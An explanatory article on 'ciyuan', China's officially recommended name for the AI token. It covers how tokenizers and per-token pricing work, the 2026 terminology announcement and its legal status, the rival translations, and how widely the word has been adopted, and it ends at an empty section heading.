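# Ciyuan: China's official name for the AI token

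## What is an AI token, and how is it priced?

*Ciyuan* (词元) is China's official name for the AI token, the small piece of text, image or other data that an AI model reads as input and generates as output. In March 2026 Liu Liehong, head of China's data policy agency, the National Data Administration (NDA), used the word at the China Development Forum and called tokens "settlement units" linking technology supply with commercial demand (Wang 2026, *The PRC's Token Economy Takes Shape*). Two days later the national committee that approves scientific and technical terms issued the name for trial use.

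AI companies had charged by the token for years before that. A fairly simple piece of software produces these tokens.

### From a sentence to a list of numbers

A language model does arithmetic, so it needs numbers instead of letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and replaces each piece with its number on that list. Most developers build the vocabulary automatically with byte pair encoding. This procedure starts from single symbols, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large sample of text, joins that pair into a new symbol, and repeats.

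Suppose the sample contains "rain" six times, "train" three times, "tail" twice and "pain" once. The pair "a" and "i" occurs twelve times, more than any other, so "ai" becomes the first new entry. The most common pair is then "ai" and "n", with ten occurrences, so they merge into "ain". Next, "r" and "ain" merge into "rain" (nine occurrences), and "t" and "rain" into "train" (three). After these four merges, the two most common words are single entries, while "pain" still takes two pieces and "tail" three. "Brain", which never occurred in the sample, is split into "b" and "rain". Real tokenizers perform tens or hundreds of thousands of merges, and many start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. A common Chinese character takes three bytes in the usual encoding, so early merges put characters back together and later ones join them into words such as 天气, "weather".

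When new text arrives, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order and looks up each resulting token's number. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them* gives the number 2266 for "red" in the middle of a sentence (including the space next to it), 7738 for "Red" at the start, and 13 for the full stop. Frequent pieces tend to have low numbers, as expected if frequent pairs merge first. The model uses the list of numbers to compute which token should come next, adds it to the list and repeats. The tokenizer then turns the finished list back into text.

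China's state broadcaster, CCTV, likened token use to electricity consumption in its programme *智能时代的“用电量”* (2026). To explain tokens, the narrator split the question "What is the weather like in Beijing today?" into five: 今天/北京/天气/怎么样/?, or "today", "Beijing", "weather", "how" and the question mark. The split is illustrative, since each model family has its own tokenizer and may divide the sentence differently.

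CCTV's rule of thumb is 1.5 to 2 Chinese characters per token, and providers' own averages fall within that range. *Token 用量计算*, the token-counting guide from the Hangzhou AI company DeepSeek, gives 0.6 tokens per character, or about 1.7 characters per token. *Pricing Overview*, from another Chinese provider, StepFun, gives 1.6 characters per token. In English, a token is about 0.75 words, according to both OpenAI and Sun and Chen (2026) in *小词元如何撬动AI大产业*, a report for the Xinhua news agency.

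These rates are averages over ordinary prose, so the count for any given sentence can differ. At DeepSeek's rate, the ten characters of the weather question, including the question mark, would come to six tokens, one more than on television. A rare word such as "antidisestablishmentarianism", the example in Kimi's *Model Pricing*, may take several tokens, while "word" usually takes one. (Kimi is the model family of the Beijing company Moonshot AI.) For an exact figure, a customer has to check the count the provider returns with each reply.

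### Pictures and sound

Models that accept images usually cut them into small square patches. A neural network turns each patch into a list of numbers in the same form the model uses internally for a piece of text, and the model then processes both in the same way.

How many tokens an image counts as is partly the provider's choice. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* divides an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into a 32-by-32 grid of 1,024 patches, then multiplies that number by 1.2 to get 1,229 tokens. According to DeepSeek's *Vision* guide, DeepSeek first enlarges images below roughly 544 by 544 pixels and shrinks large ones to about the area of a 1,300-pixel square, so no image uses more than 1,024 tokens, and a photograph 5,000 pixels square uses the same number as one 2,000 pixels square. StepFun counts every image as 400 tokens.

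For sound, an encoder similarly cuts the recording into slices a fraction of a second long and turns them into tokens, so longer recordings use more tokens. Video uses the most because it consists of so many images. According to CCTV, one minute of generated video at 720p, a modest resolution, takes more than a million tokens.

### What a provider charges for

Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference. Companies sell it to other businesses and to programmers mostly through an API, an interface that lets the customer's software send a request and receive the reply with its token counts. According to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, the company multiplies the number of tokens by the price and deducts the result from the customer's prepaid balance. Providers quote prices per million tokens because the price of a single token is too small to write conveniently.

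Output tokens cost more than input tokens because the model has to generate them one at a time. The whole request is available at the start, so the hardware can process its tokens in parallel. Each token of the answer depends on the ones before it and requires another run through the model. DeepSeek designed its V4.1 Flash model with a further difference between the two. According to the launch notice (DeepSeek, 2026), the model uses 8 billion of its 552 billion parameters (the numbers set by training) for input and 16 billion for output.

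Cached input is text that the provider has recently processed. The model retains nothing between requests, so a chat program sends the entire conversation again with every new message. To avoid repeating the computation, the provider stores the intermediate results in a KV cache. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* describes this cache as a record of what the model has already processed. When a new request begins with the same text, the provider can reuse those results and charge much less for that part. Kimi keeps the cache for five minutes by default and charges separately for writing to it.

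Models also use reasoning tokens to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI counts these as a separate category, but they aren't necessarily priced differently from the answer. In DeepSeek's documentation from early 2025, reproduced in Apidog's *DeepSeek API* (2025), the reasoning and the final answer both count as output and are charged at the same rate. A customer who receives a three-line answer may therefore have paid for several pages of reasoning. DeepSeek's V4 models reason by default, though customers can turn this off.

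The ratios between these prices vary considerably. For its K3 model, Kimi charges $0.30 per million tokens of cached input, $3 for uncached input and $15 for output. Caching therefore cuts the price of input by 90 per cent, compared with 98 per cent at DeepSeek.

### A bill worked through

TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) gives DeepSeek's prices from 10 September 2026. Off-peak, a million tokens cost 0.02 yuan for cached input, 1 yuan for uncached input and 4 yuan for output. Peak prices are double. DeepSeek's price page, published shortly before, listed peak hours as 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time on weekdays.

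In the first example, a chat user pastes in an article of 1,500 Chinese characters (about 900 tokens) with 100 tokens of instructions and asks for a summary. The model generates 600 tokens of reasoning and a 400-token answer. The 1,000 uncached input tokens cost 0.001 yuan and the 1,000 output tokens cost 0.004 yuan, for a total of 0.005 yuan, or half a fen.

An agent is a program that carries out a task by calling the same model many times and using tools such as a web browser between calls. Wang cites an estimate by the Chinese financial group CITIC that one agent task takes 10 to 100 times the tokens of a chat session. Token use grows with each call because the model is sent the whole record of the task so far. Suppose the first call carries 2,000 tokens of instructions, and at each call the model writes 400 tokens and a tool then returns another 400. Call number *k* then sends 2,000 +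 800(*k* − 1) tokens, and a task of *n* calls uses 400*n*² + 2,000*n* tokens in total. Five calls use 20,000 tokens, ten times as many as the chat exchange, and twenty calls use 200,000, a hundred times as many.

| | Yuan per million tokens | Chat exchange | Agent, 5 calls | Agent, 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input (tokens) | 0.02 | 0 | 14,400 | 182,400 |
| Uncached input (tokens) | 1 | 1,000 | 3,600 | 9,600 |
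| Output (tokens) | 4 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| All tokens | | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Cost off-peak (yuan) | | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.045 |
| Cost at peak (yuan) | | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.090 |

The twenty-call agent task uses a hundred times as many tokens but costs only about nine times as much, because more than nine tenths of its tokens are repeats billed at the cached rate. In the best case, every repeat is billed at that rate. If none were, the task would cost 0.224 yuan, five times the best-case cost.

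The squared term makes up a larger share of the total in longer tasks. At 200 calls, the same agent would use 16.4 million tokens and cost about 0.73 yuan. Cached input would account for 0.32 yuan of that, as much as all the output. This fits DeepSeek's remark that cache charges often make up a large share of agents' costs, and helps explain why the company worked so hard to shrink its cache.

### Why users began to notice

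These sums are all small, and until early 2026 few people outside the industry had reason to notice them, because people who use a chatbot for free or on a monthly subscription never see a token count. That changed with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that Chinese users nicknamed the "lobster". People installed it themselves and let it run continuously, a craze that became known as "lobster farming". Such an agent needs access to a model, usually through an API account that is charged a small amount for each step. Kimi offers both ways of paying, billing its API strictly by use and selling its membership separately.

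Sun and Chen write that a complex lobster task may take tens of thousands of tokens, while CCTV puts a single complex operation at hundreds of thousands. The five-call and twenty-call tasks above span about that range. The cost becomes significant when tasks are repeated. An agent that ran the twenty-call task every ten minutes, day and night, would use 28.8 million tokens a day, which would cost about 6.50 yuan a day at off-peak prices, or nearly 200 yuan a month. That volume is realistic at least for a business, since the steelmaker Baosteel told CCTV that some of its specialised agents use 20 to 30 million tokens daily.

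Token use also rose for reasons other than agents. An executive at Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance, told CCTV that far more people were using models, and were giving them much harder tasks than the year before. But the lobster brought the word "token" into everyday conversation. Zhou (2026), in *Huge potential of tiny tokens powering AI revolution*, a column in the state newspaper China Daily, describes it as a term that suddenly became well known alongside such agents, and clarifies that it doesn't mean the cryptocurrency unit.

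### Three things called "token"

Zhou had reason to add that, since English uses "token" for at least three things in computing. Chinese has separate words for the other two.

A login token (令牌, *lingpai*) is a string of characters that a server issues to a user who has logged in. The user's browser or app sends it with each later request so the user doesn't have to retype the password, but a thief who copies it can act in the user's name. A crypto token (代币, *daibi*) is an entry on a shared digital ledger called a blockchain, and its holder can keep it or transfer it. An AI token is a quantity of processing. It doesn't grant access to an account, and once the model has done the work there is nothing to keep or transfer. A request to an AI company's API can involve both a secret key, which works much like a login token, and AI tokens, which the provider uses to bill for the text.

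People confuse the different kinds of token, sometimes on purpose. Sun and Chen report that China's Ministry of State Security warned about the risks of using *ciyuan*, but the warning described the theft of unencrypted *lingpai* through public Wi-Fi or malicious scripts on web pages. They also found sellers on social media who urged people to hoard AI tokens as others had once hoarded Bitcoin, and offered them through "inside channels" at 30 per cent of the normal price.

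The price of AI tokens has moved in both directions within weeks, although the pitch assumes that they will become scarce and expensive. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its peak price per million tokens from $0.28 to $1.32 (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). In September it released a better model and cut its rates. Analysts cited by The Next Web estimated the cut at up to 32 per cent. Lang Liyan of the Shenzhen Artificial Intelligence Industry Association told Sun and Chen that the token is only a unit of measurement, and that the value lies in the computing power and the data.

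## What was announced in March 2026, and how official is it?

*Ciyuan* is an officially recommended name in trial use, and there is no sign that the trial had ended by early December 2026. A national standards committee has also drafted a definition of the token. The token isn't a legal unit of measurement in China, though Liu's phrase "settlement unit" can make it sound like one.

### The sequence of events

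The China Development Forum is an annual meeting in Beijing where senior officials address Chinese and foreign executives. The NDA published the full text of Liu's speech on its website on 23 March. In his best-known sentence, Liu called *ciyuan* the "value anchor" of the intelligent era and a settlement unit. *智能时代的词元经济范式* (Li and Wu, 2026), a journal article on the token economy, cites the NDA's text for that sentence.

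Wang Yunshan (2026) also used the word in a dispatch of 23 March for the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. *我国日均词元调用量突破140万亿*, which is based on information from the NDA, uses *ciyuan* throughout, with "Token" once in brackets, and describes it as something that people can measure, price and trade.

On 24 March Liu spoke at a press conference held by the State Council Information Office, the government's press office, for the Digital China Summit, due to open in Fuzhou at the end of April. The overseas edition of the People's Daily (2026) reported that he discussed the supply of data for AI, including the more than 100,000 high-quality datasets that China had built by the end of 2025. He used the new word when he gave the latest figure for token use. *我国日均词元调用量超过140万亿* (Chen Qian, 2026) reports that he referred to daily calls of "Token", "that is, *ciyuan*". *Surge of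 'tokens' signals fresh opportunities* (Cheng, 2026) lists the next steps he announced as a national system for registering data property rights and policies for a single data market, neither of which concerns terminology.

The terminology committee published its notice on 25 March. Li and Wu give the title, which translates roughly as "Announcement on releasing for trial use *ciyuan*, the Chinese name of the artificial intelligence term token". As the title indicates, the committee released the name for trial use, and it applies only in AI. Login tokens and crypto tokens keep their existing Chinese names.

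Technical Committee 609 (TC609) prepares data standards for the Standardization Administration of China. On 8 April, it asked for public comment on 22 draft standards of basic vocabulary, according to Xinhua's *China solicits public opinions on 22 national standards for data sector* (2026). The drafts give Chinese and English names and definitions for terms including "token", "data asset" and "trusted data space".

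News reports often get parts of this wrong. For example, the Chinese text of *Token中文名定了：词元*, a 2026 article on the web portal NetEase, attributes the "settlement unit" sentence to the forum, but an English passage a few lines later attributes it to the press conference. The forum is correct, because the NDA published the speech a day before the press conference.

Other reports credit the NDA alone with the name. An April report on the news site Huanqiu (2026), *低价套餐、诱导投资……“词元”热潮下这些安全风险要警惕*, said the NDA had "formally named" *ciyuan*. It also described *ciyuan* as a temporary identity card for logging in to platforms, and as electronic tickets and game skins, none of which the committee's notice covers. The Qilu Evening News (2026) likewise opened its article about the new translation, *“词元”成为Token的中文翻译*, with Liu's speech. The mistake is understandable because Liu spoke first and is far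 better known than the committee. But two days is very little time for a body that works through panels of experts, so the committee had probably begun deliberating before he spoke.

### What the National Data Administration may decide

The NDA opened in October 2023. It belongs to the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning ministry, and Liu is a member of that ministry's leading Party group.

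Qiu (2026), in *国家数据局明确八方面重点任务*, lists the NDA's tasks for the year, including guidelines for registering data property rights, a national computing network, training datasets for AI, and better ways to price the use of public data. The NDA does most of this work through plans, guidelines and pilot projects, often with other departments. At the end of 2023, the NDA and sixteen other departments issued a three-year plan for the use of data.

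The NDA has to cooperate with other departments on questions in their fields. For example, whether companies may enter data as an asset on their balance sheets is an accounting question, and the China Development Research Foundation (2024) reported Liu's promise to support the finance ministry's work on it. The NDA is also pushing for a law to promote the digital economy, which only the legislature can pass. As a bureau under a ministry, it can't issue ministerial regulations in its own name, so its parent ministry issues them.

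The NDA can therefore decide what to call the token in its own plans and statistics, and provinces, state companies and the press tend to copy the wording of central policy. But the NDA has no authority to set a scientific term for the whole country or to create a unit of measurement.

### What the terminology committee does

The committee has existed since 1985, and the State Council, China's cabinet, has authorised it to approve scientific and technical terms on the state's behalf. Panels of experts in each discipline compile a vocabulary and circulate a draft for comment, and the committee publishes the result. Sun Mingyuan (2026) reports in *全国科技名词委集中发布28部规范名词* that the panel for water engineering used AI to look for duplicates, had experts review the entries, and now has 6,848 draft terms from 22 branches of the field out for comment. In 2026 the committee approved 28 vocabularies with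 59,575 terms in all, more than half of them in public health.

A word like "token" can spread through the press in weeks, but a complete vocabulary takes years to compile. Releasing a single word for trial use lets the committee recommend it early and still change its mind after seeing how people use it. According to Sun Zifa (2026), in *中国科普作家协会发布2026年度十大科普热词*, the committee "preferentially recommended" *ciyuan*, cautious wording that also leaves room for other names.

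### Who has to use the word

The basic text on terms that the committee has fully approved is a 1987 State Council reply. It describes them as authoritative and binding, and directs organisations in research, teaching, production, business, news and publishing to use them. In 1990 the science, education and publishing authorities issued a joint notice that required new textbooks to use approved terms and made their use one measure of quality for reference books.

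How much the rule binds writers in practice depends on who checks the text. Textbooks are checked by editors and reviewers who know the approved vocabulary, so textbook writers have to follow it. The rule also formally covers software companies, but nobody reviews their price lists for terminology. Ordinary speakers can use any word they like. For example, most people in China call a kilowatt-hour of electricity a *du* (度), although the official name is *qianwashi* (千瓦时).

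*Ciyuan* doesn't have even this much force yet, because the 1987 reply concerns terms that the committee has approved and published. Nobody has to use the term during the trial.

Officials and publishers nevertheless have good reason to use the recommended name. Since 2010 the State Council's General Office has told government bodies to keep words in foreign letters out of official documents as a rule. If they need one, they should add an approved Chinese name at first use. The national language law also requires publishers to explain foreign words in Chinese where necessary. Before March 2026, officials writing about tokens had several competing translations to choose from, none of them recommended. This may also explain why the NDA, which publishes statistics on token use, wanted a settled name.

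Adoption has been uneven. The Hong Kong China News Agency (2026), in *中國官媒：用“Token”還是“詞元”事關科技話語權*, summarised a commentary that People's Daily Online published on 6 August, more than four months after the notice. The commentator complained that "Token", "Agent" and "LLM" (large language model) were still common in textbooks, policy documents and the media, and proposed keeping the English words for international exchange and using *ciyuan* in education, policy and public communication at home. Three weeks later the People's Daily (2026), in *科技新词，如何在汉语中“安家”*, itself listed "Token" among the strings of letters that readers have to get past to follow new technology. Companies aren't consistent either. DeepSeek's Chinese guide to counting tokens has the English word in its title.

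### A name, a definition and a unit

An official term only settles which word to use. People can agree to say *ciyuan* and still disagree about what counts as one, such as whether an image patch does. A definition in a national standard can settle that, but it doesn't necessarily make every *ciyuan* the same size, which a unit of measurement requires.

| | Official term | Definition in a national standard | Statutory unit |
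|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | Terminology committee | State standards authorities, from a technical committee's draft | State Council |
| What it settles | The Chinese word | What the word covers | A fixed quantity, with its name and symbol |
| Who has to follow it | Schools, publishers, media, research bodies and companies, mostly without penalties | Usually only those who adopt it, or whose contracts or regulations refer to it | Everyone who measures for trade or official purposes, with limited exceptions |
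| Status of *ciyuan* | Recommended, on trial | Draft, out for comment in April 2026 | None |

Vocabulary standards are normally voluntary in China, so companies can ignore them unless a regulation, tender or contract refers to them. The standard's definition can then decide a dispute. Xinhua reported that TC609 intends the drafts to support teaching, research, production, business and technical exchange in the data sector.

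The Metrology Law, which the legislature passed in 1985, governs statutory units. These consist of International System (SI) units, such as the metre and the kilogram, and others the state has selected, such as the litre and the tonne. The State Council publishes their names and symbols. A terminology notice, a vocabulary standard or a speech by the head of the NDA can't add a statutory unit.

The kilowatt-hour is a useful comparison because CCTV likened token use to electricity consumption. It has an official name and a fixed size of 3.6 million joules, whichever company supplies the power. The meters used to bill households must pass checks under the Metrology Law, and a customer who doubts a bill can have the meter tested against a public standard. There is no comparable standard for checking a disputed token count, since the number depends on the provider's own tokenizer.

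In July 2026 Li and Wu called for rules for converting tokens between models, a public register of tokenizers, disclosure of how providers count tokens, and audits of the counts. They argue that without these measures platforms could use the token as a tool of private control, because companies and public buyers can't compare what different services really cost. If they are right, the token lacks most of what makes the kilowatt-hour a dependable basis for bills.

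None of this prevents companies from charging by the token. A print shop can charge by the page even though the page isn't a statutory unit, as long as the customer accepts the shop's definition of a page. "Settlement unit" describes this kind of commercial practice, and Liu's use of the phrase gave it political support but no new legal status. The NDA's later language was similar. In August 2026 CCTV called *ciyuan* an important yardstick for metering, pricing, trading and settling AI services, and reported that the NDA would "explore" business models suited to the industry.

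### Where the trial and the draft standard stand

*全国科技名词委2026年收录近6万条科技名词* (Gao, 2026), a news report on the committee's annual meeting of 20 November 2026, lists *ciyuan* among the "hot words" of current research, alongside brain–computer interfaces and neutrino astronomy. But such lists only show what researchers are working on, and the committee keeps them separate from its approved vocabularies.

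*Ciyuan* could be in one of the 28 vocabularies approved this year. Nearly all of them are medical, but the second edition of the automation vocabulary has 5,660 terms and a part on pattern recognition and artificial intelligence. Neither Gao nor Sun Mingyuan mentions *ciyuan* as an entry in it, and approval of such a widely discussed word would probably have made the news. Sun Zifa, writing on 8 November about another list of popular terms, described the March release for trial use without mentioning any later approval. The trial is therefore most likely still running.

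The draft definition also seems to be unfinished, as there is no report that the authorities have adopted it. That isn't surprising after only eight months, since a comparable standard took much longer. Wan (2026), in *《数字政府 术语》国标发布*, describes the history of that standard, a vocabulary of 90 terms for digital government. A data centre run by Jiangsu province proposed it in April 2023, and its drafters held nearly 20 rounds of discussion. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration had approved it by September 2026, almost three and a half years later, and it takes effect in February 2027.

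## Why was "ciyuan" chosen over other names?

*Ciyuan* was probably chosen because Chinese programmers already used it and it fits with their other words for dividing up text. Several other names were better suited to images and sound, but they were less established or already meant something else.

### Where the word came from

Chinese news reports credit Qiu Xipeng, a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai, with translating "token" as *ciyuan* in 2021. His textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (神经网络与深度学习) came out in 2020, so it can't confirm that date.

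Qiu may well have helped to establish 词元 as the word for a language model's tokens, but he wasn't the first to use it for a piece of text. By 2012 the source code of IK Analyzer, a free tool that splits Chinese text for search engines, used 词元 for the resulting pieces. The Chinese second edition of *Dive into Deep Learning*, a popular textbook by Aston Zhang, Li Mu and colleagues, also translates "token" as 词元 and defines it as the basic unit of text.

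Other researchers made different choices at the time. *NMT语料库中语符不平衡度的测评研究* (Wang Haibo, Yu Lili and Wang Hongwei, 2023), a machine translation paper submitted in October 2021, uses *yufu* (语符, "language symbol") for "token". The journal published it two years later with that word still in the title. *Survey of Subword Segmentation for Neural NLP Models*, a set of Chinese lecture slides from November 2021, leaves "token" in English.

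### What *yuan* means

The first character, 词 (*ci*), means "word". The second, 元 (*yuan*), originally meant "head" and came to mean "first" or "origin". In modern technical vocabulary it usually means a basic element, as in 单元 (unit), 元素 (chemical element), 元件 (component) and 神经元 (neuron). *Ciyuan* therefore roughly means "word element". 元 is also the name of China's currency unit, which has led some people to read *ciyuan* as a kind of money.

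In March, the Qilu Evening News gave a grander explanation, quoting a line from the *Book of Changes* in which *yuan* (元) is the chief of all goodness. It added that the character gives a cold technical word some cultural warmth. That may help people like the name, but engineers had been building terms with 元 for decades without thinking of the classics. For example, mainland communications engineers call the smallest element of a digital signal a 码元, "code element".

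### The rival names

The debate in early 2026 was largely about the first character, since the three main rivals also ended in *yuan*.

Xinzhiyuan (新智元), a Chinese news outlet that covers AI, promoted *zhiyuan* (智元, "intelligence unit"). This name works equally well for text, pictures and sound, and gives customers some idea of what AI companies are selling. The outlet had an obvious interest in the name, which contains two of the three characters in its own. The robot maker AgiBot may have had an interest too, since its Chinese name is 智元. An official term that was also a brand name would have been awkward. *Zhiyuan* would also have been misleading, because a token doesn't measure intelligence. A full stop counts as one token, and a model can use thousands of tokens to reach a wrong answer.

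Yang Bin, a professor at Tsinghua University, proposed *moyuan* (模元, "model unit"). The character 模 appears in the Chinese words for "model" (模型) and "modality" (模态), the technical term for a kind of data such as text or images. The name would therefore have suited models that handle several kinds of data. Yang had no obvious commercial stake in it. The main difficulty is that "model unit" sounds like a part of the model, such as a parameter, whereas tokens are what the model reads and writes.

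*Fuyuan* (符元, "symbol unit") is arguably the most accurate of these names, because the entries in a tokenizer's vocabulary are symbols and need not be words. However, the proposal seems to have had no prominent backer. Engineers in Taiwan also already use 符元 for the signal element that mainland engineers call 码元, so adopting it would have created a new ambiguity between mainland and Taiwanese usage.

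Some proposals were based on sound. *Why "偷啃" Is the Perfect Chinese Translation for AI "Token"*, a post on the technology blog Old Zhang's AI Learning, argued for *touken* (偷啃), roughly "to nibble in secret", because its consonants, vowels and stress are all close to the English and it could become a meme. The meaning loosely fits an agent using up a prepaid balance overnight, but the word is probably too informal for the NDA to use when publishing a daily total.

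The older translations already had other meanings, *lingpai* for login tokens and *daibi* for crypto tokens. *Daibi* had another disadvantage, because in 2017 Chinese regulators banned companies from raising money by issuing crypto tokens.

The last option was to keep the English word "token". This suited programmers and AI companies, who already used it in code, manuals and price lists and would not have had to maintain two vocabularies. Chinese writers also use abbreviations such as "AI", "GDP" and "CT" in Chinese sentences without much trouble. However, "token" is a full English word with several meanings, and a reader who doesn't know English can't guess any of them.

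### How the committee chooses

An earlier case shows how the terminology committee deals with such disputes. In 2017 astronomers discovered the first known object to enter the solar system from outside and named it 'Oumuamua, Hawaiian for a messenger from afar. The Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao (2018) reported that the committee's astronomy panel had many candidates for a Chinese name, most of them faithful to the Hawaiian meaning, including 远方客 ("guest from afar") and 访客星 ("visitor star"). The panel chose one member's later suggestion, *Aomomo* (奥陌陌), which writes out the sound in characters that hint at mystery and strangeness.

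*Aomomo* appeared in the press soon after the discovery, but Wen Hui Bao reported that it was still awaiting formal approval in February 2018, because the panel first reviews feedback on a trial name. It is therefore normal that *ciyuan*, as a new term, was released quickly and has a long trial.

The committee's general rules favour names that are accurate, short and limited to one meaning, and that fit with related terms and established usage. Nearly all the candidates had two characters, so length didn't separate them. *Ciyuan*'s main advantages were probably its fit with related terms and its established usage. Chinese programmers call a tokenizer a 分词器 ("word splitter"), its vocabulary a 词表 ("word list") and a fragment of a word a 子词 ("subword"). A student who knows these terms can easily place 词元 among them, which isn't true of 智元 or 模元. 词元 was also already in textbooks and software.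 This explanation is inferred from the committee's rules, not from a record of its deliberations.

*Ciyuan* does less well on accuracy and on having a single meaning, and most of the linguistic objections concern these two points.

### Is a token a word?

Many tokens are only parts of words. Developers gave up on vocabularies of whole words because no list can include every word that might turn up. Single characters avoid that problem, but according to the 2021 lecture slides, they make the text much longer for the model to process, and Chinese, Japanese and Korean have too many of them. Unicode, the international standard for encoding writing, contained 144,697 characters by then, most of them very rare. Subwords are a compromise between whole words and single characters. A tokenizer that works on bytes can even split a rare Chinese character into pieces that no one can read.

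Some definitions of *ciyuan* obscure this. In December, the language magazine Yaowenjiaozi (咬文嚼字) defined it as the smallest semantic unit that a language model understands, processes and generates, according to the Beijing Youth Daily's *2026年十大流行语公布* (2026). Linguists call the smallest unit of meaning a morpheme, such as "un-" or "happy" in "unhappy". Tokens don't need to have a meaning. Neither "b" nor "rain", the pieces of "brain" in the earlier example, has anything to do with brains.

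The name fits images and sound less well, because a patch of sky, for example, isn't language. Yaowenjiaozi's definition stipulates that in models that handle several kinds of data, a *ciyuan* is the smallest discrete unit into which they divide images, speech or video. Researchers writing in English have extended "word" in a similar way. The 2020 paper that popularised cutting pictures into patches for this type of model is titled *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*.

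A more general reply is that technical names don't have to be literally true. "Atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", and physicists kept the name after splitting it. A closer precedent comes from Chinese textbooks on compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine. They call a token a 词法单元, or "lexical unit", even when it is a bracket or a plus sign, and *ciyuan* reads almost like an abbreviation of that term. This reply is good enough for specialists, who learn the definition along with the name. It is less helpful for the general public, who may reasonably conclude that one *ciyuan* is one word and misjudge their bills.

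The objection that 词元 already has a meaning in linguistics is correct, though that usage is fairly narrow. Some Chinese linguists use it for "lemma", the dictionary form of a word, such as "run" for "runs" and "ran". Linguists also use "token" in a sense older than the AI one, for a single occurrence of a word in a text, while a "type" is a distinct word. The *Electronic Multilingual Terminological Dictionary* gives the example "a good wine is a wine that you like", which has nine tokens but seven types because "a" and "wine" each occur twice.

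| English term | What it counts | Usual Chinese term |
|---|---|---|
| Token, in linguistics | Each occurrence of a word | 形符 |
| Type | Each distinct word | 类符 |
| Lemma | Each dictionary word, whatever its form | 词目, sometimes 词元 |
| Token, in AI | Each piece the tokenizer produces | 词元 |

The overlap matters most in computational linguistics, where one paper may need both senses. A program that reduces words to their lemmas starts from text that a tokenizer has already split, so a paper that uses 词元 for both tokens and lemmas will confuse readers. The simplest solution is to use 词目 for "lemma", as many linguists already do.

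In speech, *ciyuan* can also be confused with other words. It sounds exactly like 词源, "etymology", and differs only in tone from 次元, "dimension", which young people know from 二次元, the usual name for anime and comics culture. Context normally makes the meaning clear, as with many other Chinese homophones.

### The argument from national standing

Supporters of *ciyuan* also have political reasons for wanting a Chinese name. The most forceful statement is the August commentary from People's Daily Online, summarised by the Hong Kong China News Agency. The commentator made three claims, some more convincing than others.

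One argument was that readers can't work out the meaning of "Token" by looking at it, so English terms make new technology harder for ordinary people to understand and widen the digital divide. This is plausible, since a Chinese reader can at least see from 词元 that it has to do with words. But a Chinese name still has to be explained. In September, more than five months after the committee's notice, the China Youth Daily (2026) wrote in *当"Token"成为价值标尺* that most people still found the concept somewhat unfamiliar.

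The commentator also argued that because language shapes thought, long-term dependence on foreign terms would confine Chinese scientists to existing frameworks and make original theories less likely. The record of Chinese AI companies is evidence against this. DeepSeek and its competitors introduced new methods and developed models used around the world while writing "token" in their Chinese documentation.

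The remaining claim was that whoever defines the core concepts controls the scientific discussion, and that depending on others' definitions is harder to see than a technical gap. The terminology committee has similar concerns. In a Guangming Daily report, *"词元"等入选年度学科研究前沿热点词*, Zhang Xiaohua (2026) linked the committee's work to building a Chinese-language system for science and to technological self-reliance. A committee official explained that "lunar time" was among the year's notable terms because the major space powers all want a say in defining it.

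Lunar time is a poor comparison, though. Countries that send spacecraft to the Moon will need a shared clock, and those that help set it gain influence. Translating "token" into Chinese sets no such standard. The developers who build each tokenizer determine what counts as one token, and Chinese developers were already doing that for their own models while using the English name.

The case for keeping the English word is strongest for specialists, who need to read foreign papers and work with foreign software. The commentator accepted English for international exchange, so the disagreement is about Chinese texts for Chinese readers. For those texts, the access argument is enough to justify a translation, without the larger claims about thought and power.

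### Who uses the word

By late 2026 *ciyuan* was the normal word in Chinese policy documents, but it hadn't replaced "Token" among engineers, sellers or customers. Many writers used both, often with one in brackets after the other.

A Peking University survey form from August, *中国词元经济优秀实践案例* (2026), uses 词元 for business questions and "Token" for technical performance. It asks organisations whether they are producers, distributors or consumers of 词元, and how far they have cut the cost of each one. Under technical performance, it asks for the output rate of "Token", measured in "tokens/s".

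A Beijing Youth Daily opinion piece from early December, *读懂年度词汇"Token"蕴含的创新情怀* (2026), shows the same split. It uses 词元 when describing Beijing's September plan to develop the industry and similar policies in more than ten provinces and cities, but "Token" when describing what companies sold on shopping sites during the November sales and what universities gave their students for free.

Two end-of-year lists show how unsettled the usage is. On 1 December Yaowenjiaozi put 词元 at the top of its ten buzzwords of 2026. Its editor, Huang Anjing, told the Beijing Youth Daily that the word had moved from specialists to the general public. Around the same time, the online dictionary Youdao chose "Token" as its word of the year. According to the opinion piece, users looked it up 17.32 million times in 2026, and searches in March were 398 per cent higher than in February.

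Neither choice measures how often people use each form. Yaowenjiaozi is known for correcting other people's Chinese, so it could be expected to prefer the recommended name. People use Youdao to look up English words, and its figures show that millions came across "Token" and wanted an explanation. The columnist attributes the March jump to people returning to work and school after the Spring Festival. Liu's speech and the committee's notice also came in March, so publicity for the Chinese name may have sent people to look up the English one.

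*Ciyuan* also appeared in November on a list of ten popular-science terms. Gao (2026) reports in *2026年度"十大"科普热词发布* that the organisers analysed large collections of Chinese text before experts made the final choice. The terminology committee that had recommended the word was one of the organisers, so the list may be weaker evidence of actual use than this method suggests.

*Ciyuan* is little used outside Chinese, even in the state media. The English-language China Daily reported Yaowenjiaozi's list under the headline *'Token' tops magazine's buzzwords list for 2026* (2026) and translated the winning entry as "token" throughout. It quoted Zhou Chenmeng, a museum curator at a Beijing university, who expects most of the ten buzzwords to fade but thinks this one will probably enter general vocabulary.

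## What is a "settlement unit", and is ciyuan a currency?

A settlement unit, as Liu used the phrase, is the quantity that determines how much a customer owes for an AI service. The customer pays in yuan or dollars. *Ciyuan* isn't a currency, and Chinese policy since March 2026 hasn't brought it closer to being one. The claim that it is meant to rival the dollar rests mostly on one character of the name. A more serious version is about what would happen if much of the world bought its AI from China.

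### What Liu's phrases mean

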